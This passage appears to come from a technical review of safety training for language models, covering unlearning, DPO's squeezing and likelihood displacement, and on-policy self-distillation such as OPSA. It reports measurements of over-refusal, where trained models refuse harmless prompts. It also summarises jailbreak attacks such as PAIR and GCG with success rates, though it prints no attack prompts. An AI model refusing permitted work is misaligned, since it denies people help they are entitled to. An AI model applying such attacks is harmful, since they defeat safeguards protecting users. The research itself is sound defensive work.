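The ripple effect is weakest for requests that can be answered in many different ways. Two answers on how to build a pipe bomb will share most of their steps, but two articles arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was inflated may use entirely different arguments, so penalising one has little effect on the other. Requests like this account for many of the successes of PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. On unseen requests, PAIR succeeded against Safe Unlearning 15% of the time on Llama-3.1 and 26%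 on Mistral. Political persuasion, the subject of the template experiment, is therefore probably a poor target for unlearning.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues looked for other gaps with 240 harmful questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, to attack Llama-3.1 after Safe Unlearning. Some failures involved implicit harm, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality. In others, whether the request was harmful depended on context or policy. For example, instructions for building a chemical sprayer may be used for farming or for poisoning people.

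The "unseen" requests in the main experiment also probably involve kinds of crime similar to those in the training requests, because the researchers split HarmBench at random. Zou and colleagues ran a harder test for Circuit Breaker. They divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested it on all six. Each model was well protected against the category it was trained on, and its protection against another category depended on how closely the two were related. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected more widely than training on cybercrime did. A developer who borrows harmful answers should therefore collect them across many kinds of harm.

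### How unlikely the borrowed answers were

An answer from an uncensored model might seem to be something the target model would never write. The researchers' measurements suggest otherwise. They used perplexity, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

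Before unlearning, Llama-3.1 had a perplexity of 1.80 on the uncensored model's answers to the training requests, and Mistral had 1.96. The text was therefore fairly predictable to both models once the answer had begun. Llama-3.1 is closely related to the uncensored model, but Mistral comes from another company, so relatedness can't explain both results. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1's perplexity on these answers rose to about 1.7 million.

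Low perplexity doesn't show that the model would have started such an answer. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, so the perplexity is 1.67. If the probability of the first token drops to one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.78, because the other 199 tokens dominate the average. Yet the model would now begin that answer once in a million attempts. This matters for safety training because a model that refuses usually does so from its first few words.

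The openings of the borrowed answers don't seem to have been very unlikely for the target model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues print two harmful answers that begin with "Here". Before unlearning, Llama-3.1 gave that word a probability of 0.354 in one and 0.230 in the other. It also complied with 25% of the unseen requests when they were worded plainly, and with 67.8% under the handwritten jailbreaks. These figures come from the version fine-tuned on harmless conversations, which may have weakened its safeguards. The borrowed answers were therefore off-policy but similar to answers the target model sometimes gave. The results may not carry over to a model that almost never complies, where penalising improbable answers can cause the squeezing effect, in which probability shifts to whatever answer is already most likely.

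### Changing who writes the text to forget

The ripple-effect study did not vary the source of its harmful answers. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the source of the forget set, the text that a model should unlearn, while keeping the training methods fixed, but it tested for knowledge rather than refusal. Experts assembled the WMDP benchmark's forget sets on biosecurity and cybersecurity, a process that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

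For comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote a textbook on each subject, given only the subject's name. It first listed ten subfields, then 20 points for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, and wrote five chapters on each of these 800 points. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. They also had the model write textbooks about the Harry Potter novels and compared these textbooks with excerpts from the novels.

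Zhu and colleagues scored each trained model by averaging two percentages, the relative fall in its accuracy on the target subject and the relative change in its general abilities. A model whose accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 67.5% to the 25% expected from guessing, with no change in its general abilities, would score about 31.5. The scores in the table are averages over two target models and three methods, including RMU and Circuit Breaker.

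| Subject | Expert-curated text or original novels | Textbooks by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 22.4 | 17.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 |

The experts' text did better in five of the six biosecurity comparisons. In cybersecurity, the textbooks had a higher average only because of one case, in which the experts' text cut Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 50.2% to 3.7%. Without that case, the experts' text has a slightly higher average. The textbooks did better than the novels in all six comparisons, perhaps because they state facts about the story more directly than the story does.

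How the model wrote the text also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini listed key facts about biosecurity, the average score was only 8.7, and with RMU the list did not change Llama-3's knowledge of the subject. Removing the intermediate steps from the textbook method made the text more repetitive and lowered the biosecurity score from 17.8 to 14.2, but made little difference in cybersecurity. Variety probably helps for the same reason that broad categories of harm did in Zou and colleagues' test.

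Zhu and colleagues also had each target model write its own forget set, which they tested with Circuit Breaker. Mistral's sets worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama-3 did worse with its own biosecurity set than with GPT-4o-mini's. This is one of the more direct comparisons between negative examples from the target model and those from another model, and neither source was consistently better. However, the forget sets contain textbook sentences, which differ greatly from harmful answers, and the models wrote them only once, before training.

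A target model can write harmful answers too. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) showed that developers can induce aligned models to supply harmful answers for safety training.

### Fresh answers and fresh attacks

The stricter form of on-policy unlearning uses responses the model generates during training. *CUSE* (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to make it forget facts about particular people. The model still answered 57.0% of questions about those people correctly after training on a fixed set of stored responses, compared with 11.2% after training on responses it generated along the way. The difference is large, but the test covered personal facts rather than harmful instructions, and the method changes the model's token probabilities differently from NPO.

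*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser idea of on-policy training to jailbreaks. The current model determines which attack prompts to train on, but it doesn't write the answers. The researchers start with about 200 jailbreaks. In each round, they measure how poorly the model predicts a standard refusal to each one, discard those it already handles, and create variations on the rest. They then find the internal connections that contribute most to the word "Sure", a typical start to a compliant answer. The safety part of the training changes only those connections, pushing the model towards a refusal and its representations towards those of safe text. The researchers also train the whole model on general data to preserve its other abilities. They call the method unlearning, although it doesn't penalise any harmful answers.

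On a test set of about 70,000 jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 4.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 16.4% to 12.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 28.8% to 22.4% for Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for Llama-3. Few safety methods reduce both attack success and over-refusal. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded more often when the researchers kept the set of jailbreaks fixed, even when that set covered all three types of attack.

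This result supports updating attacks as the model changes, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of doing so, because new variations made the updated set more varied than the frozen one as well as more current. The test was also fairly close to the training data, since both took their harmful requests from the same list of 50 and shared most of their jailbreak methods, though not the same templates.

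The study also tested Safe Unlearning, with much weaker results than in the original. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reduced the attack success rate only from 16.4% to 15.7%. The trained model refused just 5.4% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 29.6% for Llama-3.1 in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' experiment. The models and attacks differ, so neither result refutes the other. The second team's settings may have unlearned the harmful answers less thoroughly, which would explain both the weaker protection and the lower over-refusal. Measuring perplexity on harmful answers would have helped to check this.

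## Penalising answers the model would almost never give

Llama-3.1 and Mistral might occasionally have written the uncensored model's answers themselves, but a model with stronger safeguards might give those answers almost no probability. Penalising them could then do harm, because a penalty also changes the probabilities of unpenalised answers, and these side effects are worst when the penalised answer was already rare.

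### What one penalty does to the other answers

At each step of writing, a language model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To penalise option $y$, training moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\log p_y$ fastest. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the option's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit. A step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

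$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y.$$

The penalised logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a model can begin its answer in four ways and the step size is 1, which is far larger than in real training but makes the changes easy to see:

| Option | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
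| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When training penalises D, B's logit rises by 0.20 but A's rises by 0.70, so B's probability falls. A's probability rises by 0.10. Only 0.008 of that comes from D, which had little probability to lose, and the rest comes from B and C. When training penalises A instead, B, C and D all gain probability.

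For a small step, the log-probability of an unpenalised option $i$ changes by

$$\eta\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

The sum of squares is about 0.54 here, so when D is penalised, only A has a probability high enough to make the bracket positive. Penalising A instead makes the bracket positive for every alternative. The formula also shows that the side effect is worse when the penalised option is rarer or the distribution is more concentrated on one favourite.

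Whether this is good for safety depends on which answer the model already favours. Suppose someone asks for a phishing email. A, the most likely answer, is a stock refusal, B is a refusal with an explanation, C is a question about the purpose, and D is the email. Penalising D makes the email even rarer, but it also makes the stock refusal more common at the expense of the more thoughtful replies, B and C.

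Now suppose the request comes with a jailbreak that works. A is the phishing email in the target model's own words, B is a refusal, C is a question, and D is a phishing email as another model would write it. Penalising the other model's email raises the chance of the target model's own email from 0.70 to 0.80 and cuts the chance of a refusal from 0.20 to 0.14. Penalising the target model's own email would instead raise the chance of a refusal to 0.28.

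This example treats the two emails as unrelated options. In a real network, penalising one harmful answer can also suppress similar ones through the ripple effect, and the outcome depends on which influence is stronger.

Including a chosen answer also changes how the logits move. At the first token where the chosen and rejected answers differ, DPO raises the chosen token's logit by $\eta$ and lowers the rejected token's by $\eta$, up to a common factor, and the effects on all other logits cancel. After that token, the two answers give the model different contexts, so the effects no longer cancel exactly. Unlearning without a chosen answer doesn't have this cancellation to protect the other logits, even at the first token.

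### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) called this shift of probability towards the most likely answer the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple classifier, the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. The other options share the gain equally if all options start out equally likely, but if one option dominates, all the rest lose probability.

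They then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked how likely the models were to produce the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to unrelated questions and random strings of words. All of these eventually became less likely during DPO.

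The missing probability had gone to the models' likeliest tokens. In one run, the summed log-probability of the likeliest token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers (−130 to −90). Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. More SFT before DPO made the decline steeper, probably because it had already concentrated the distribution and made the rejected answers less likely.

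Their remedy is to make the rejected answers less rare before penalising them, by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers and then applying DPO as usual. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary version's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary version.

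In safety training, this remedy would mean first teaching the model to write phishing emails and then relying on DPO to undo that training. It also may not work reliably. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tested it on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and adding the extra SFT lowered it by 12.2. The remedy did reduce the damage to unrelated answers, whose log-probability fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. The two studies used different models and mostly different measures, so the remedy could improve a model's answers without protecting the probability of the chosen ones.

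### When the chosen and rejected answers are too similar

DPO can also go wrong when the rejected answer is likely. Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement whenever the loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, and they call it catastrophic if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues observed that the probability of chosen answers could fall, and linked this to limited model capacity and the number of training examples. Razin and colleagues later showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained models to prefer one word to another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability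 rose most.

The cause lies in how the model represents words. It computes each logit as the inner product of a vector for the word and a vector for the text so far. DPO pushes the text's vector towards the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is:

| Word | Vector | Change in logit after a step along "No" − "Never" = (−1, 1) |
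|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, which is what DPO is meant to do. But "Never" is the more negative word, so training the model away from it also moves the model away from negative words in general. "Yes" gains the most, although it isn't in the pair.

The refusal experiment had a similar problem, since most of its self-generated pairs contrasted two refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate more than halved, and the rate for Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model from Google, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts kept out of training. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered refusal rates, so the problem wasn't specific to refusals.

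To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{+}_k,\; \sum_{k} h^{-}_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{+}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the model's internal representations at each position in the chosen and the rejected answer. A high score means that this model represents the two answers similarly. On UltraFeedback, subsets of 512 pairs with higher scores always led to larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the falls.

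The 5% of pairs that had prevented the fall in refusals were those with the lowest length-corrected scores. Training on them raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Filtering this strictly means discarding most of the samples a developer has paid to generate and label. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using similar pairs as comparisons that guide the search for a better model, instead of training on them with the usual loss.

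The refusal experiment shows that on-policy pairs can do damage, but only if "on-policy" is used in its looser sense, because the researchers stored the answers before training. As the model began to comply more often, fresh samples taken during training would have produced more pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, with the refusal marked as chosen. Those pairs might have halted the decline.

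The experiment shows that a pair isn't safe merely because the target model wrote it. The researchers also trained on answers that other models had written and people had labelled. With these pairs, the chosen answers became more likely and refusal rates didn't fall. The off-policy pairs clearly did better here, although the contrast within the pairs probably mattered more than who wrote them.

### Why fresh samples limit the damage

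Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, and treat the whole answer as one option. The answer appears in a fraction $p$ of on-policy samples, so the average push on its logit is $\eta\,p(1-p)$. Each training step on a stored copy pushes the logit by $\eta(1-p)$, which is 100 times as strong when $p$ is 0.01 and a million times as strong when $p$ is one in a million. On-policy training stops penalising the answer once the model stops giving it.

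In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without this correction. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, and lowers it if the reward is negative. When applied to stored bad answers, it has the same flaw as gradient ascent, because it keeps lowering their probability no matter how low it already is.

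Their method, TOPR, gives each stored bad answer the weight

$$w(y) = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the probability the answer had under the model that wrote it. If that probability was 0.01 and the target model's has fallen to 0.0001, the weight is 0.01. Good answers keep a weight of 1, so the model can still learn one that it currently finds unlikely. The researchers also proved that putting any floor above zero under the weight for bad answers would make the objective unbounded again.

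In a test of this, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems and was then trained on them. Plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed and most of its output became unusable. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Removing the wrong solutions kept training stable but gave much lower accuracy than TOPR. The best results came when correct solutions carried only about 10–20% of the weight. Stored negatives can therefore be very useful if their influence fades as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

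Fresh sampling doesn't remove every problem. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied single GRPO updates using eight newly sampled answers to each maths question. In some cases the correct answers became barely more likely, or less likely. The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right or in the wrong format, so the penalty also fell on correct steps. But dropping all penalties lowered one model's average performance by 1.3%, so the researchers weakened the penalty only on the tokens that did most harm.

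A harmful answer can also share harmless steps with a good one, so on-policy safety training may face the same difficulty. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) connects this problem with the squeezing effect. In its analysis of models that use search tools, wrong answers do the most damage to correct ones when the wrong answers are improbable or closely resemble the correct ones.

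*SPS* (2026) reports squeezing during reinforcement learning as well, with a loss of variety in the model's answers. This is compatible with the self-correction argument, because an answer that the model samples can still contain rare tokens. If unlikely candidates together have 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token answer will include about two of them. Fresh sampling therefore makes penalties on rare tokens less common but doesn't eliminate them. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives squeezing for GRPO and finds that, when training penalises a token, the logit of the most likely alternative rises the most.

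### Limits built into the loss

DPO's push weakens as the gap between the two answers grows, but this brake doesn't stop both answers from becoming less likely.

The reference model doesn't prevent displacement, even though the derivation of DPO starts from a penalty for drifting away from it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The same loss also follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Under a fairly mild assumption, the best solution to that weaker problem cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, chosen or rejected, to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original value.

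They therefore replaced the penalty with one that is smallest when an answer keeps its original probability, which in effect strengthens the constant $\beta$ as an answer becomes less likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO preferred | New loss preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
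| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The new loss stopped the decline but barely improved on the original model. Stopping DPO after one pass would have done at least as well here.

Reference-model ratios have another weakness when the rejected answer comes from another model or a person. Negative preference optimization, for example, starts at full strength on every answer, even one the model would give once in a trillion tries, so it limits how far training pushes a rare answer but doesn't weaken the first push. TOPR's weight would be small from the start if another model assigned the answer a much higher probability than the target model does. But TOPR requires the other model's probabilities, which a developer may not have and which don't exist for human-written answers.

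Mouiche and Bahi's gate looks at the current probability instead. It multiplies the rejected answer's term in DPO by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is 1 divided by the perplexity, so the penalty is at half strength at a perplexity of 10 and at about 8% at a perplexity of 20. In the Pythia-410M experiment, the chosen answers' log-probability rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, and unrelated answers lost 1.4 instead of 27.6. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew less than under ordinary DPO, so a larger gap isn't necessarily a sign of better training.

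In safety training, the gate can miss answers that open in a way the model almost never would. Llama-3.1's perplexity on the uncensored model's answers was 1.80, which would leave the penalty at almost full strength. That seems right for answers the model might give, but even a very unlikely opening barely changes an answer's perplexity. A second version of the gate, which uses the probability at the tenth percentile of the answer's tokens, would also miss such an opening. A gate for safety training would probably need to check the opening separately.

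### Safety tests of the predictions

The closest tests come from unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimization to make a small Llama model forget facts about invented authors. The model had learned to answer that one author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Training cut that sentence's probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." Tracking groups of answers during training showed the same pattern. As the penalised answers became less likely, other answers that the original model had favoured became more likely, and these tended to mean the same thing as the penalised ones.

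Their solution is to penalise the model's own most confident answers along with the original one. A developer can sample these once before training or keep sampling as the model changes. On the WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge, the researchers compared the two approaches using Zephyr-7B, where 25% is the accuracy expected from guessing:

| Training | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
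|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| Negative preference optimization | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| With the model's own answers added | 26% | 27% | 54% |

Both methods removed most of the hazardous knowledge, but adding the model's own answers preserved much more of its general knowledge. The results support combining borrowed negative examples with samples from the target model, but they don't directly test penalties on rare answers, because the model gave the invented author's sentence almost every time before training.

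Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, tested DPO on 20,000 pairs of answers from SafeRLHF. For each pair, they measured how much the request reduced the model's uncertainty as it processed each answer. They then trained separately on the half of the pairs where the two reductions were similar and the half where they differed. Training on the second half produced larger gaps between chosen and rejected answers but slightly less safe models. For Mistral-7B, training on the first half gave results that were 1.28% better on StrongREJECT and 4% better on XSTest.

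This agrees with Mouiche and Bahi that a wide gap can be misleading, but the proposed correction is different. It weakens training on whichever answer the request makes more predictable and strengthens training on the other. For harmful requests, the more predictable answer was usually the safe one, so the method would often penalise the harmful answer more strongly, whereas the gate would weaken that penalty if the harmful answer were rare. The two methods measure different things, so the results don't show which is better for safety.

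In one of the failed attempts in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, DPO's measure of success on the training pairs became perfect, but the answers the model wrote didn't change at all. By contrast, *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports a clear success with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using answers the model had given under jailbreaks as the rejected ones. On about 2,000 prompts about Native Americans, a group absent from the training data, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. The rejected answers were presumably fairly likely under the jailbreak prompts, so squeezing should have been weak. But this success doesn't show that rarer answers would have worked worse.

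A direct test would group several harmful answers to the same requests by how likely the target model was to begin them, then penalise one group at a time. None of these four studies reports that comparison. Safe Unlearning suggests that the danger is manageable when the borrowed answers are reasonably likely and SFT on refusals shifts the lost probability to refusals.

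## Correcting the model on its own sampled failures

A penalty makes a bad answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. A developer can instead let the model answer a harmful request and show it, token by token, what a safer version of itself would have written. OPSA, which Fu and colleagues published in May 2026, works this way. Of three methods that use the same prompts, it stays closest to the model's own behaviour. SafeChain uses answers from another model, and ThinkSafe comes closer by using stored refusals from the target model.

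### From borrowed refusals to the model's own

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless, and had the reasoning model R1-70B answer each prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five answers safe, then picked one answer at random. This left 40,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 18,000 of them with harmful prompts.

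They also tried answers from GPT-3.5 to the same prompts. With these, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe answers to 95.2% of StrongREJECT's prompts, up from 36.4%, but its score on a coding test fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. With R1-70B's answers, the coding score held at 39.6%, but only 53.4% of the StrongREJECT answers were safe. GPT-3.5 wrote no chain of thought, so the two sets of answers differ in format as well as author.

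Requiring five safe answers favours prompts that the answering model already handles well. A prompt that it answers safely 90% of the time has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of being kept, while one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. Lee and colleagues applied the same rule to Qwen3-8B's own answers, sampled without any instruction to refuse. On their safety average, where lower is better, the trained model scored 21.3%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 19.6%. ThinkSafe, which adds the instruction, scored 4.5%. The model's own answers are therefore not enough without the instruction, which helps by producing refusals to requests that the model would otherwise answer.

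Training a model on its own refusals also seems to protect its other abilities. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model on each other's answers, Qwen's average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 percentage points. The models were about the same size, so the loss didn't come from learning from a much larger model.

### How OPSA corrects an answer

OPSA trains one copy of the target model, called the student, and keeps a second copy frozen. Suppose the prompt asks for a phishing email. The student writes an answer, which may be the email or a refusal. The frozen copy then processes the same prompt and the student's answer, preceded by a strict instruction to refuse. At each position in the answer, the frozen copy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these.

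For harmless prompts, the copy is instructed to help fully and not refuse, so the same procedure discourages over-refusal. The student never receives either instruction and has to learn to behave as the instructed copy would.

The loss samples an answer from the current student, measures how far its next-token probabilities are from the instructed copy's at each position, and adds up the differences:

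$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSA}} = \sum_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c_x, x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $c_x$ is the instruction for the prompt $x$, which depends on whether the prompt is harmful, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. With invented probabilities for the first token after the phishing request, a step of size 1 would push the logits as follows:

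| First token | Student | Instructed copy | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| "I" (as in "I can't") | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| All others together | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Each push is the copy's probability minus the student's. A plain penalty on "Here" would have raised every other token in proportion to its current probability, which is how squeezing begins. In OPSA, the copy determines where the probability goes, and the push falls to zero once the two models' probabilities match.

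Unlike SafeChain and ThinkSafe, which train on no harmful answers, OPSA trains on any harmful answer the student generates. These answers are on-policy negative examples in the strict sense.

The divergence can also be computed in reverse, with the student's probabilities first. The version above mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the copy, while the reverse mainly penalises it for giving too much to tokens that are unlikely under the copy. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which gives the copy a written policy, uses the reverse because safety training mainly needs to prevent violations, not reproduce every acceptable reply. Fu and colleagues average the two in their main experiments. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average led to 15.4% harmful answers and 6.4% refusals of harmless prompts, compared with 11.8% and 10.3% for the version above and 13.6% and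 8.5% for the reverse. Both results for the average fall outside the range of the other two versions, so some of these differences may be noise.

### Choosing the instruction with the teacher flip rate

OPSA works only if the instruction makes the copy safer than the student. To check this before training, Fu and colleagues measure the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it:

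$$\text{TFR}(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\ \text{is unsafe and}\ f(c, x_i)\ \text{is safe}\big],$$

where $f$ is the frozen model's most likely answer and $c$ is the instruction. If the model answers 80 of 100 requests unsafely and the instruction turns 60 of those answers into safe ones, the rate is 60%.

GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and the researchers trained models with three of them. The weakest told the model to "refuse silently" and flipped 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers. The strongest also ruled out safer or educational versions of the request, and flipped 77.5%. After training on 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones, the model trained with the weakest instruction gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench's requests, and the one trained with the strongest did so for 5%. For all three models tested, a higher flip rate led to a safer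 model after training.

Fu and colleagues write that over-refusal did not increase correspondingly, but their detailed results show a clear increase. Qwen3-0.6B's refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strongest, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 0% to 19%. The flip rate covers only harmful requests, so a developer who chooses an instruction by this rate alone may pick one that makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. Fu and colleagues also measured the flip rate on HarmBench, which they later used for testing, so the HarmBench results may be slightly too favorable.

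A long written policy can cause a related problem. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) finds that when a copy of the model is given a list of safety principles, its replies become short and cautious, with little variety. A student trained to match the copy would learn to reply the same way, so the method first adjusts the copy with extra SFT.

### Corrections in the first few tokens

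Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between the copy and the model at each token of 500 answers that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave to harmful prompts. It peaked within the first 10 tokens and subsided after about the 30th. It was largest at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting that starts a document, such as "Title". SFT on stored refusals weights every token equally, so much of its training goes to text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

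After training, OPSA matched the copy in these early positions better than ThinkSafe did. This is weak evidence for OPSA, since its loss rewards exactly this match.

The two models may also diverge little later in an answer because the instructed copy has started to comply too. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, had the instructed copy finish unsafe answers from their openings, and the longer the opening, the less often the copy brought the answer back to safety. If the copy is complying, training on that part of the answer teaches the student nothing useful or even reinforces the failure.

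Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but roughly half of this part came from punctuation, common words and other differences unrelated to safety. Their version stops each answer at the longest length from which the copy can still reliably recover, and trains only on tokens that mark a turn towards refusal or a discussion of risk. It uses about 2% of the tokens and half the computation for writing answers, but improved both safety and reasoning compared with training on every token.

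### Harmfulness, over-refusal and reasoning

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models with each method, and the table gives the results for three of them. The figures for harmful answers are averages over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The reasoning scores are averages over five tests of maths, science and coding.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | XSTest safe questions refused | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Reasoning |
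|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 65.9% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain | 46.7% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe | 19.0% | 5.1% | 24.4% | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA | 15.4% | 5.2% | 7.6% | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 49.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SafeChain | 40.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe | 13.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA | 3.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% | 72.0 |
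| Qwen3-8B, none | 27.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SafeChain | 34.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 1.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, OPSA | 1.9% | 1.1% | 11.3% | 86.6 |

Most of the gain in safety came from replacing another model's answers with the target model's own refusals. Averaged over all five models, harmful answers fell from 41% with SafeChain to 17% with ThinkSafe and 12% with OPSA. Over-refusal rose from under 2% with SafeChain to about 10% with ThinkSafe, then fell to 7% with OPSA. OPSA's clearest advantage is in reasoning, where it averaged 67.9, compared with 64.8 for ThinkSafe and 68.3 for the untrained models. But on Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA refused nearly three times as many harmless WildJailbreak prompts as ThinkSafe.

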